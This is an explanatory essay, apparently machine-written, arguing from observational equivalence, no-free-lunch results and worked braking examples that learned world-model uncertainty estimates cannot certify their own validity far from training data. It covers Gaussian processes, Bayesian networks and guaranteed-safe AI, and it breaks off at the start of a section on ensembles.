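# Why no learned uncertainty estimate can certify its own validity far from data

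## World models, uncertainty estimates and what "far from data" means

A world model is a mathematical description of how a system's actions change its environment. Engineers used to write such models by hand, mostly from physics, and often still do. In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts the parameters of a neural network until the network's predictions match a record of what followed past actions. Many learned models also output an estimate of how far off their predictions might be. Users need this estimate most for inputs unlike anything in the record, where the record can't be used to check it. Whether it can be checked some other way matters for robotics, and even more for proposals to prove that an AI system is safe, because such a proof may depend on a learned model's error.

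### A prediction and a second output about it

Suppose a warehouse robot carries loads and has to brake. The state *s* contains its speed, the weight of its load and the condition of the floor, and the action *a* is the braking force. A learned world model is a function *f* that maps the pair *x* = (*s*, *a*) to a predicted next state, here the spot where the robot comes to rest. An uncertainty estimate is any number, interval or distribution that the model outputs to describe the possible error in its prediction, for example "within 10 cm of the predicted spot, with probability 95%".

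Some recent video models have this form. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, built a network that takes camera frames and a planned sequence of robot-arm movements, and generates the video that should follow, together with a confidence value for every small patch of it. The confidence is the predicted probability that the patch lies within a chosen distance ε of what a real recording would show. To train this output they compared generated videos with recorded ones and marked each patch *y* = 1 if it fell within ε and *y* = 0 if it did not. One version of the method then penalises the confidence *q* by (*q* − *y*)². If patches of some kind are accurate with frequency *p*, the average penalty is

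$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2,$$

which is smallest at *q* = *p*, so training pushes the confidence towards the true frequency. But the average runs over inputs that the training distribution produces, and Mei and colleagues state in their limitations that the theoretical guarantee holds only there. Even on Bridge, a standard dataset of robot-arm recordings, confidence tracked error rather loosely: the correlation was −0.37 for this version and −0.17 for one that accepts any ε.

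Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ConfAL-WM*, define confidence in nearly the same way, as the predicted probability that a local error falls below a threshold. When they moved their video model to a new collection of robot tasks, they first trained the confidence output on 6,248 episodes from that collection, a quarter of the total, and then used its scores to decide which tasks should get more of the training data. A rough ranking of tasks by difficulty is enough for that purpose, so the probabilities themselves don't need to be accurate.

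### Chance and ignorance

Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing how the world works, rather than from chance in the outcome. Whether a die is loaded is an epistemic question that enough rolls will settle, but the next roll of a fair die is still a matter of chance. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) drew this distinction for networks that interpret images and warned that an estimate of chance alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data.

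There is a standard formula for the split, which Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, use as a common language between physics and machine learning. Write θ for a hypothesis about how the world works (in practice, one setting of the network's parameters) and *D* for the data. Then the variance of an outcome *y* at input *x* is

$$\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x,D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{chance}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\theta\mid D}\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,\theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

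Suppose two equally probable hypotheses remain for a 10 kg load. One predicts a stopping distance of 2 m and the other 3 m, and both include random scatter with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The chance term is 0.01 m² and the epistemic term is 0.25 m², so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which hypothesis is correct. Haußmann and colleagues point out that the division between chance and ignorance can depend on the model, since a die roll is chance only for a model that does not track the die's motion.

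The epistemic term measures disagreement among the hypotheses the method has kept. If they all err in the same direction, the term is small, however large the model's ignorance is. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show this on an artificial curve that oscillates quickly, with almost no noise, on the left side of its range. They fitted an ensemble, meaning several networks trained separately on the same task, and the networks shared an error on the left. The ensemble's output counted that error as noise and gave a low epistemic uncertainty there. This happened at inputs where there were data.

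Two more terms describe what a learner brings to the data. A prior is the set of probabilities that a Bayesian learner gives to hypotheses before seeing data, for example 90% for "stopping distance grows smoothly with load" and 10% for "the tyres begin to slip above some load". Inductive bias is broader and covers everything in a learning method, besides the data, that makes it prefer one way of extending the data over another. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) mentions the convolutional networks used for images as an example. Their architecture makes the network treat an object in much the same way wherever it is in the picture, without having to learn this from the training images.

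### Unfamiliar, accurate, valid

Now let the robot pick up a 40 kg load, when the record stops at 20 kg. People make three different claims about such a case and often run them together:

- "This input is unfamiliar." The record contains nothing like it.
- "My error here is at most *e*." The robot will stop within, say, 10 cm of the predicted spot.
- "My statement about my error is valid." An interval is valid at an input if it contains the true value at least as often as it claims, at that input.

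A model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about one that a test rates as familiar. A load in a colour that the camera has never recorded is unfamiliar, but the robot will still stop where the model predicts. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They measured how far each picture's internal features lay from those of the training pictures, a common test for unfamiliar inputs. The test scored 0.537 at detecting the dogs, where 0.5 is chance, because training had not required the features that separate dogs from cats. Tests based on the classifier's own uncertainty also did badly. Across 14 larger models, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, these tests accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. They also wrongly flagged familiar images that contained several objects, which made the correct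 label ambiguous.

Li and colleagues conclude that these methods measure something other than unfamiliarity. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not be enough for a safety argument, because it would not measure how large the model's error is on those inputs.

A claim about error is easily confused with a claim about validity. A network could output "at most 10 cm" for every input, and at 40 kg that might happen to be true. Validity concerns how often the procedure behind the number would be right at this input, counting over the chance in the outcome and over the different training records the procedure might have received. To certify validity is to establish it from stated premises, so that anyone who accepts the premises must accept the result. A designer could add another output that rates the uncertainty estimate, but an algorithm would have to fit that output to the same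 record, so the same question would arise about its validity.

Researchers usually report calibration, which is a weaker property. A model is calibrated if the events to which it gives probability *p* happen with frequency *p*. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. This frequency is an average over all cases. Suppose 5% of the robot's runs take place on wet floors, and its 95% interval contains the true stopping point on every dry run and on no wet run. The interval is then perfectly calibrated, because it is right in exactly 95% of runs, even though it is always wrong on wet floors. Haußmann and colleagues say that coverage at a fixed input is a much stronger requirement than coverage on average, and that it typically cannot be met without further assumptions.

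Learned uncertainty estimates can still be useful away from the training data. Mei and colleagues recorded 50 new robot trajectories with changed backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or grippers. They report that the confidence values remained calibrated, with low confidence in the parts of the video that the model got wrong. I read this as real evidence about those five kinds of change, but obtaining it required recordings of what happened under each one. Also, the items attached to the gripper (a towel, soft toys) changed its appearance but left the arm's dynamics roughly the same.

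### What counts as far

The support of the training data is the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce. If the warehouse never issues a load above 20 kg, a 40 kg load lies outside the support. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) defines extrapolation in these terms and explains that it is a special problem because the data-generating distribution does not specify how outcomes depend on inputs outside the support.

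This definition is too generous for some textbook distributions. A bell curve has positive density everywhere, so formally every value is on its support. If the temperature in the warehouse follows a bell curve with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 3 °C, a day at 50 °C or hotter is ten standard deviations out and would turn up about once in 10²³ draws, so no real record will contain one. *Engression* (2023) concedes the same point when it moves from theory to samples, where the empirical support is always finite. In practice, "far from data" has to include inputs that the training distribution produces so rarely that the sample contains none nearby.

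One traditional way to define "nearby" uses the convex hull, the set of all points that can be reached by averaging data points. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) attributes to King and Zeng the definition of extrapolation as prediction outside the hull, but prefers to define it by low density of training points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that above about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the hull. Even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions, so by the hull definition nearly every picture that an image network handles correctly would count as far from its data.

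The hull also includes inputs that it should exclude. Suppose the record holds loads under 5 kg and loads between 15 and 20 kg. A 10 kg load is inside that range but has no examples near it. Some uncertainty estimates miss such gaps. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) fitted small networks to a noisy sine wave observed in two separate clusters, and one common approximation to Bayesian inference gave error bars about as wide in the gap as at the data. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found cases with five-dimensional inputs where two such approximations were more confident between the clusters than at them, while exact inference in a closely related model correctly gave wider error bars in the gap. Those networks are old and tiny, but Haußmann and colleagues still write in their 2026 review that whether an estimator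 reports more uncertainty after a shift in the inputs depends on the method.

A new combination of familiar features is harder to spot because each feature looks ordinary on its own. The robot may have braked on wet floors with light loads and on dry floors with heavy loads, but never on a wet floor with a heavy load. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) studies this situation when each training example varies a single factor and the test inputs vary several at once. One example is predicting the effect of a drug combination from responses to single drugs. Even when each dose is well within the range of the data, two drugs may interact in a way that the single-drug responses don't show.

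An input can also be far from the data in a direction that doesn't matter. Repainting the whole warehouse changes every pixel in the camera image but doesn't affect the stopping distance, while a thin film of oil changes few pixels and may double it. When Li and colleagues restricted the distance calculation to the feature directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images, detection improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed samples of the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the directions that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on two others. Density has a related weakness, since its value at a point changes with the coordinates used to describe the input.

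A measure of distance already assumes which differences matter. Which ones matter depends on how the world responds to them, which is what the world model has to learn.

### Why a safety proof needs an error bound

Claims of validity matter most in guaranteed-safe AI, a family of approaches that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined and named. These approaches aim to give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee using three components. The world model predicts how each of the AI system's possible actions would change its surroundings. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does.

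A safety proof relative to a world model needs a bound on the model's error before it can guarantee anything about the real world. Suppose a verifier proves that, inside the model, the robot always stops at least 30 cm short of a person. If the model's error is at most 10 cm, the real robot stops at least 20 cm short. If the error may reach 50 cm, the proof is still correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the real robot stops before reaching the person. The bound also has to hold at the inputs the robot will meet in use. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that many learned models are confidently wrong in novel situations, and they advise assuming that inputs will shift after deployment, partly because powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. They therefore ask for a world model that represents its own uncertainty, and they consider several ways to build one, some with far more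 human auditing than others. If the model is a neural network, the obvious candidate for the bound is the network's own uncertainty estimate. The proof would then depend on that estimate at inputs where the robot would stop in different places in two possible worlds, even though both worlds could have produced the same training data.

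## The argument from two worlds that produce the same data

Two possible worlds are observationally equivalent if they give the training data the same probabilities but differ elsewhere. Training on the same data produces the same model in both worlds, so the model's estimate of its own error is also the same, even at inputs where the true error differs. An invented numerical example, used again in later sections, illustrates this.

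### Braking at −5 °C

Suppose engineers record how a car brakes on dry roads at 5 to 30 °C. On these records they train a network that takes the speed and the air temperature and outputs an interval for the stopping distance, with a claimed coverage of 90%. One night the car has to brake from 25 m/s (90 km/h) at −5 °C. Its stopping distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where *v* is the speed, μ is the friction between tyres and road, and *g* is 9.81 m/s².

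In the grip world, μ is 0.8 at every temperature and the car stops after about 40 m. In the ice world, μ is also 0.8 above freezing, but below 0 °C moisture on the road turns to ice, μ falls to 0.1, and the car needs about 319 m to stop. The two worlds are identical between 5 and 30 °C, so any set of records from that range is equally probable in both. Even a million more stops in that range would not help the engineers tell which world they are in.

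The argument has three premises:

1. Whatever a learner reports, including any report on its own reliability, is a function of the data, its built-in assumptions and its random seeds.
2. Two worlds can give the data identical probabilities.
3. Those two worlds can differ at the query.

Let *D* be the records, *S* the random seeds (which determine, for instance, the network's starting weights) and *A* the training procedure with everything built into it. The reported interval is *C* = *A*(*D*, *S*). *D* has the same distribution in both worlds and *S* doesn't depend on the world, so *C* has the same distribution in both. If *C* is valid at −5 °C in the grip world, it misses 40 m at most 10% of the time. If it is also valid in the ice world, it misses 319 m at most 10% of the time. It therefore misses one or the other at most 20% of the time:

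$$\Pr(40\in C \ \text{and}\ 319\in C)\;\ge\; 1-0.1-0.1 = 0.8 .$$

An interval that contains both values is at least 279 m long. The 80% bound cannot be improved, because a procedure could reach it by using its seed to output 30–330 m in 80% of runs, 35–45 m in 10% and 310–330 m in 10%. A network that outputs 35–45 m on every run has full coverage in the grip world and none in the ice world.

The records are also compatible with values other than 0.1 for the friction on a frozen road. For any stopping distance *L*, there is a possible world in which μ at −5 °C equals *v*²/(2*gL*). For example, μ = 0.032 gives a stopping distance of 1 km, and μ = 0.0032 gives 10 km. Let *U* be the upper end of the interval. For the interval to be valid in all these worlds, Pr(*U* ≥ *L*) must be at least 0.9 for every *L*. As *L* grows, the events *U* ≥ *L* shrink towards the event *U* = ∞, so Pr(*U* = ∞) is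 also at least 0.9. If the possible worlds are not limited, the interval must therefore be unbounded in at least 90% of runs.

An engineer would object that no road is that slippery, and would sensibly keep the interval finite by setting a lowest plausible friction. That limit is an external assumption, meaning a premise about the world or the deployment that the training data do not establish. The claim that the braking formula still holds below freezing is also an external assumption.

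### What else a learner could draw on

The first premise, though it looks almost trivial, rules out the common hope that a model might detect when it is wrong. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes a learning algorithm as a probability distribution *P*(*h* | *d*) over predictors *h* given data *d*, and points out that only the data connect this distribution to the distribution of true functions in the world.

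A learner can also receive assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, distinguish data-only algorithms, which map data to conclusions, from model-dependent ones, which also take an explicit model as input. They argue that many standard methods are model-dependent, and that it is fair to expect such methods only to do as well as possible relative to the model they receive. This is compatible with the two-world argument. If the engineers supply the assumption "friction does not depend on temperature", the learner outputs 35–45 m in both worlds, and the interval is valid in every world where the assumption is true. The assumption is false in the ice world, but the learner cannot detect this because it receives the same data and the same assumption there.

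Adding other kinds of data helps more. If the network had also trained on text describing icy roads, the grip world would have to contain all that text even though its roads never freeze, and few people would take such a world seriously. A broader record therefore shrinks the set of equivalent worlds, but the argument still applies to queries that record doesn't settle. A friction sensor on the car would settle the −5 °C query directly by measuring friction at that temperature. Unlabelled data from the new conditions, such as winter temperatures without stopping distances, can't distinguish the two worlds because they have the same distribution in both. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) uses such data to adjust a world model's coverage when the policy changes, provided the new inputs lie within the old support and follow the same dynamics.

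### Grading the estimate with a second estimator

If the first estimate can't vouch for itself, a natural idea is to train another model to check it. Let the first network output 35–45 m at −5 °C, and let a second one output *q*, the probability that this interval contains the true stopping distance. The right answer is *q* = 1 in the grip world and *q* = 0 in the ice world. Under the squared penalty that Mei and colleagues used for their video model, the penalties in the two worlds add up to

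$$(1-q)^2 + q^2 \;=\; \tfrac12 + 2\left(q-\tfrac12\right)^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac12 .$$

Since *q* has the same distribution in both worlds, its average penalty is at least ¼ in one of them. The engineers could match that bound without a second network by answering 50% every time. The second network's output is also a function of data, assumptions and seeds, so the first premise applies to it. The same is true of a third network that grades the second.

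Holding back some of the records doesn't change this. In cross-validation, a researcher fits several methods to part of the data and keeps the one that best predicts the rest. Here the rest also consists of stops at 5 to 30 °C. Wolpert notes that a scientist who follows this procedure is herself a learning algorithm, since she applies a fixed rule to turn data into a prediction. He compares her with a colleague who always keeps the method with the worst score. Without an assumption about the world, there is no formal reason to prefer her predictions to his at inputs outside the data. Wolpert adds that it is hard to imagine a scientist siding with the colleague, and that the preference for cross-validation must correspond to some prior, though one that is hard to write down.

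The engineers might also keep a log of how reliable the network's intervals were when conditions changed in the past, say from asphalt to concrete, and train a model on the log. Wolpert also gives an example of this form, in which two professors design search algorithms and the learner sees whose algorithm won on each past problem, then bets that the usual winner will win again. He shows that this bet does worse than its opposite in as many universes as it does better. The engineers likewise need an assumption before they can treat the log's entries about concrete as evidence about ice.

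A novelty detector is a more modest second estimator because it only has to recognise inputs outside the support, but training doesn't guarantee even that. *Local Support Learning* (2026) gives an example with data in two blocks, from −3 to −2 and from 2 to 3. A single bell curve fitted to them peaks at 0, in the middle of the gap, so any density threshold that accepts both blocks also accepts the whole gap, even with unlimited data. In another example, a classifier makes no errors in training and still accepts a region of length 10 outside the support. No training objective that uses only the data distribution depends on the size of this extra region, and methods that do limit it get that information from another source.

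Unfamiliar conditions are easy to detect in this case because a thermometer is enough to show that it is −5 °C. A driver can respond by slowing down, but the warning "unfamiliar" is the same whether the car needs 40 m or 319 m to stop.

### Wolpert's average over all worlds

The two-world argument resembles a much-disputed theorem that Wolpert published in 1996, and it is easy to assume that objections to the theorem also defeat the argument. The theorem concerns off-training-set error, which is the error on inputs that do not appear in the training set. For a yes/no function *f*, a predictor *h* trained on data *d*, and an input distribution π, it is

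$$E_{\text{OTS}}(d,f)=\frac{\sum_{x\notin d}\pi(x)\,|h(x)-f(x)|}{\sum_{x\notin d}\pi(x)} .$$

Wolpert proved that averaging this error over all possible functions *f*, with equal weight on each, gives ½ for every learning algorithm, the same as for random guessing.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone who has tasted six kinds has to predict whether the other two are tasty, so four combinations of answers remain possible. Whatever the person predicts, both predictions are right under one combination, one is right under two, and neither is right under the last. Averaged over the four combinations, the error is ½ for every method of prediction.

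Critics object to the equal weights. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) notes that learning is impossible if all distributions are equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace the same criticism to Rao and colleagues in 1995, and argue that Wolpert needed to justify the uniform weights and never did. He did defend them in 1996, calling the uniform case the average case rather than a pathological one. By 2020 he described the uniform distribution as a tool for proving other results, and denied that the theorems are an argument for it.

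The two-world argument assigns no probabilities to the worlds. It shows that a short interval can't be valid in both the grip world and the ice world. Someone who thinks the ice world has a probability of one in a thousand can reasonably be 99.9% confident in the interval 35–45 m, but that confidence comes from the assumed probability, which the records didn't supply. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) argues for a universal bias towards simple worlds, which could supply such probabilities, but that bias would be a prior over worlds and not a result of the braking tests.

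Without the average, the conclusion is also more moderate. It applies only where equivalent worlds disagree, and it doesn't imply that all learners are equally good or that learning is hopeless. A network can still predict stopping distances at 20 °C very well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald similarly restate the no-free-lunch result as the claim that every data-only algorithm does badly in some situation where another does well. The network that outputs 35–45 m does badly in the ice world, where one that outputs 310–330 m on the same records would do well.

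Baxter (1999), in *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*, objected instead that the error measure is pathological when averaged over training sets, because the test distribution changes with every training set, as if an adversary chose the test after seeing the training examples. Baxter showed that if the test distribution is fixed, Wolpert's assumptions force the training and test distributions to have disjoint supports. He compared this to training a network on handwritten characters and then asking it to recognise faces. He agreed that nothing follows about the network's performance, but said nobody would train a network that way. He also pointed out that the theorem does not apply when training and test images come from the same distribution, even if the input space is so large that test images practically never repeat training images.

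Baxter accepts the claim about inputs off the support but doubts that it matters. His doubt is reasonable for the average accuracy of a face recogniser in ordinary use. But the claim matters for a car tested in summer, which may well be driven in winter. His doubt also raises a fair question about how well the argument holds when the supports overlap a little.

### One bit that training data do not remove

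Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example small enough to work out completely. There are two regions, *X* = 0 and *X* = 1, and a hidden bit *J* that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Outcomes are fair coin flips in region 0, whatever *J* is, and equal *J* in region 1. All the training data come from region 0, and the query is in region 1.

The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between *J* and the outcome at the query, which is how much one would learn about *J* by seeing that outcome. Here it is one bit, and it stays at one bit however many coin flips one observes in region 0, because those flips carry no information about *J*. A single observation in region 1 reveals *J* and reduces the mutual information to zero. In the braking example, *J* would determine whether there is grip or ice, and one stop at −5 °C would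 reveal which.

Kendall and Gal helped to spread a common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that enough data can remove. Young uses the construction against this definition. Uncertainty about the bit *J* is clearly epistemic, since anyone who knew *J* would have no uncertainty left, but removing it takes data from another place, not more of the same data. Young therefore separates uncertainty that more samples reduce from uncertainty that only a different way of collecting data reduces, and objects that an engineer can't tell from a single epistemic number whether to collect more samples or to collect data differently.

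Now suppose an outcome in region 1 matches *J* only 90% of the time. The epistemic part of the uncertainty is then about 0.53 bits, and the rest is chance. Data from region 0 still do not change the epistemic part, while Young's bound implies that ten observations in region 1 reduce it to below 0.01 bits on average.

More training data can raise the epistemic term. In a second construction, the possible worlds agree on inputs from −3 to 3 and differ in how strongly the outcome varies outside that range. At an input of 4, the measured term rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) as the number of training points went from 2 to 32. This small increase occurs because extra points sharpen the prediction under each world at 4. The two predictions become easier to tell apart, so the learner would learn more from observing an outcome there.

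Calibration checks don't expose the problem. A predictor that outputs 50% for every query in region 1 is perfectly calibrated over many draws of *J*, and Young notes that it passes every calibration diagnostic. But in any one world, it is still uncertain about something that a single observation would settle. Young also proves that disagreement within an ensemble can be far above or far below the true epistemic term.

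To add overlap, Young lets a fraction η of the training samples come from region 1. For any η above zero, enough data eventually remove the uncertainty. But if outcomes there match *J* with probability 1 − ε, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains on average as long as the number of samples *n* satisfies

$$n\,\eta\,(1-2\varepsilon)^2 \le \tfrac12 .$$

With ε = 0.1, this holds up to about 780 samples if one sample in a thousand comes from region 1, and up to about 78,000 if one in a hundred thousand does. The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the overlap.

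The braking argument weakens just as gradually. Suppose one recorded stop in 100,000 takes place at −5 °C, and the engineers have 1,000 stops. The chance that their records contain any cold stop is about 1%, and otherwise the two worlds still produce the same records. An interval that is valid in both worlds must therefore contain both 40 m and 319 m at least 79% of the time, instead of 80%. With 300,000 stops, the records have about a 95% chance of containing a cold one, which would let the learner tell the two worlds apart. So the second premise requires only that a sample of the available size probably contains nothing that distinguishes the worlds, even if their probabilities aren't identical.

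Young offers a partial test of whether a query is of this kind. If training data carry no information about which world is the real one, the epistemic term never falls as data accumulate, so a significant fall refutes that hypothesis. In simulations, the test rejected the hypothesis in all ten runs where the data were informative and in none of the ten where they weren't. A flat term doesn't confirm the hypothesis, however, because the term may be falling too slowly to notice. The test also requires a known list of possible worlds with their probabilities.

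### Short lists of worlds, and worlds nobody arranged

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* that the problem can remain even when only a few worlds are possible. In their setting, there are infinitely many inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and the true labelling rule is one of at least three known candidates. The learner trains on correctly labelled inputs drawn from a distribution *Q*. Its error is the probability of a wrong label under a test distribution *P* that gives every input nonzero probability. Yang and colleagues show that there is a *Q* with infinitely many possible inputs such that, for every learner and every sample size, at least one candidate rule makes the learner's error exceed a fixed level with probability at least one half.

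The proof is the two-world argument again, reached from learning theory and without a prior or an average over worlds. With three rules and only two labels, at least two rules agree at each input. Since there are infinitely many inputs, some pair of rules, *u* and *v*, agrees on infinitely many of them. Let *Q* draw only from those inputs. The labelled sample is then the same under *u* as under *v*, and so is the predictor *h* that the learner outputs. Wherever *u* and *v* differ, *h* is wrong under one of them. If *P* gives those inputs a total probability of Δ, then

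$$\text{error}_u(h) + \text{error}_v(h) \;\ge\; \Delta ,$$

so at least one of the two errors is Δ/2 or more.

A companion theorem covers the favourable case, in which *Q* gives every input some probability and the list of *M* candidates is finite. One sample size then works for all of them. Let α be the smallest probability that *Q* gives to the inputs on which two candidates differ. The chance that a sample fails to separate some pair is at most *M*(*M* − 1)(1 − α)ⁿ. For ten candidates and α = 1/1,000, about 7,500 examples bring this below 5%, and for α = 1/10,000 it takes about 75,000. The required sample size grows as one over the overlap, as in Young's construction. Yang and colleagues conclude that a guarantee always depends on both the candidates and how training inputs relate to test inputs. The engineers have only two candidate worlds, but no number of summer stops can tell them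 which one they are in.

Yang and colleagues picked *Q* precisely to hide the difference, and their theorem establishes only that some training distributions are hopeless. It therefore proves nothing about a particular car until someone names two worlds that fit the car's records and disagree at the query. Such a pair can exist even when nobody the data to mislead a learner. In the braking example, a summer test schedule is enough, and both worlds exist before anyone chooses a learner. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* gives a medical example in which researchers have a drug trial in adults and want to know how the drug affects infants. Nobody designs such a trial to mislead, but the researchers still need knowledge from outside it before they can conclude anything reliable about infants.

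The reply has force against far-fetched worlds. If the road has a heated surface, the engineers can reasonably rule out the ice world and report 35–45 m. Anyone who accepts that the road is heated should then accept the interval, so this counts as certification. But it depends on an external assumption that somebody has to check by inspecting the road.

The argument does not imply that models are usually wrong off the support. Yang and colleagues give an example in which a learner is right from the start but can never establish that it is. The inputs are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either every label is 0 or exactly one input has the label 1. A learner that outputs "always 0" until it meets a 1 is correct from its first observation if every label is 0. But after any number of observations, the single 1 could still be at any later input. The learner is right because it ranks "always 0" first among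 the rules that fit the data, and it had that ranking before it saw any data.

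## What sets the reported uncertainty where there are no data

To report an uncertainty at −5 °C, a learner needs some way of ranking the many curves that fit the summer stops equally well. Engineers rarely write this ranking down. It follows from technical settings, such as the spread of a network's starting weights or when training ends. Where there are no data, these settings determine the reported uncertainty, and they differ between the common families of estimators.

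### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a prior over curves, and its uncertainty is simple enough to work out by hand. It treats the values of the unknown curve at different inputs as random quantities with a joint bell-curve distribution. A function called the kernel gives the covariance of any two values, which is how strongly they vary together. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, use a standard kernel that depends only on the distance *d* between the inputs. With a scale *s* added, it is

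$$k(d) = s^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the curve around its prior mean before any data arrive, and the length scale ℓ is roughly how far the input must move before the curve changes much.

Suppose there is one noise-free observation at distance *d* from the query. For two jointly bell-curve-distributed quantities, observing one reduces the variance of the other by the squared covariance divided by the variance of the observed one. The variance left at the query is therefore

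$$s^2-\frac{\left(s^2e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}\right)^2}{s^2}=s^2\left(1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}\right).$$

The variance is zero at the observation and approaches the prior value *s*² as *d* becomes much larger than ℓ. The observed value doesn't appear in the formula, so with *s* and ℓ fixed, the variance depends only on where the engineers measured.

If one unit of distance is 10 °C, the query at −5 °C is at *d* = 1 from the coldest recorded stop, which is at 5 °C. The variance there is 0.63*s*² with ℓ = 1 and 0.04*s*² with ℓ = 5. If *s* is 20 m and the prior mean and observed stopping distance are both 40 m, the 90% interval is 40 ± 26 m with ℓ = 1 and 40 ± 6.5 m with ℓ = 5. Neither interval contains 319 m, the stopping distance in the ice world. Even with ℓ = 1, *s* would have to be at least 213 m for the interval to contain it.

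More summer stops make the interval narrower in both worlds. With ℓ = 1, adding a stop at 15 °C lowers the variance from 0.63*s*² to 0.55*s*². As noise-free stops fill the range from 5 to 30 °C, the variance at −5 °C approaches zero, because curves drawn from this kernel are so smooth that any stretch of one determines the rest.

D'Angelo and Henning present this kernel as a case where uncertainty behaves well, since it shrinks only around the training points. This helps detect unfamiliar inputs. But the size of the reported error is right only if the real curve below freezing varies as much and as gradually as the kernel assumes.

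### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a prior over its weights instead of over curves. Each setting of the weights produces a curve, so the weight prior implies a prior over curves, but it is hard to see which one. Very wide networks are an exception, because with a suitable weight prior they become Gaussian processes. Their kernel then depends on the activation function, the simple nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. The most common one is the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Setting both inputs equal in the ReLU kernel that D'Angelo and Henning give, for one hidden layer and a single input *x*, yields the variance before any data:

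$$\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\left(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2x^2\right),$$

where σ_w² and σ_b² are the prior variances of the weights and of the constant offsets. This grows without limit as *x* moves away from zero. With a cosine activation, the variance levels off instead.

The variance given by the formula also depends on where the input scale puts zero. Take σ_b² = 1 and σ_w² = 2, which gives 2 + 2*x*². If the engineers enter temperature in degrees Celsius, the prior variance at −5 °C is about a fifteenth of that at 20 °C. If they enter it in kelvin, it is about five sixths. Engineers usually shift their inputs so that zero is in the middle of the data. The variance then grows away from the data, which is more sensible, but it does so because of the shift.

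D'Angelo and Henning studied cases where Bayesian inference is exact, because poor uncertainty estimates are often blamed on bad approximations to it. On data in two clusters, the uncertainty of several common architectures did not follow the distribution of the inputs. Small networks, which they sampled with an accurate but slow method, behaved similarly. They also describe a model class with only two hypotheses that differ everywhere. In the braking example, these could be "friction is 0.8 at every temperature" and "friction is 0.4 at every temperature". A few summer stops rule out the second, so correct Bayesian inference reports no epistemic uncertainty at −5 °C, even in the ice world. D'Angelo and Henning argue that prior knowledge that helps a network generalise can also remove the disagreement between hypotheses that would have flagged an unfamiliar input.

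The prior contributes even more in the largest models. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, estimate epistemic uncertainty for language models as ‖*g*‖², where *g* measures how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. This assumes that all weights are equally uncertain and independent. They defend the assumption partly by arguing that the data constrain only a small subspace of a large model's weights, so elsewhere the posterior follows the prior implied by weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. They set the overall scale to 1, so ‖*g*‖² can rank inputs but can't measure the size of an error. Combined with an estimate of the uncertainty due to chance, the ranking scored 0.63 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where 0.5 is guessing. On TriviaQA,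 a test of factual recall, it was close to guessing.

Estimating the weights' uncertainty from substitute data can be worse. Grünefeld and colleagues split the training data of a small symmetric problem in half by location and computed the uncertainty from each half. Each estimate was too high where its half had no data and too low where it had plenty, although the network was the same.

*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) suggests that this freedom in choosing the prior may be one reason so little research has evaluated the quality of epistemic estimates.

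### Ensembles

Many practitioners avoid priors by training an ensemble of networks from different random initial weights and treating the networks' disagreement as the epistemic uncertainty. Young proves two theorems about what this disagreement measures.

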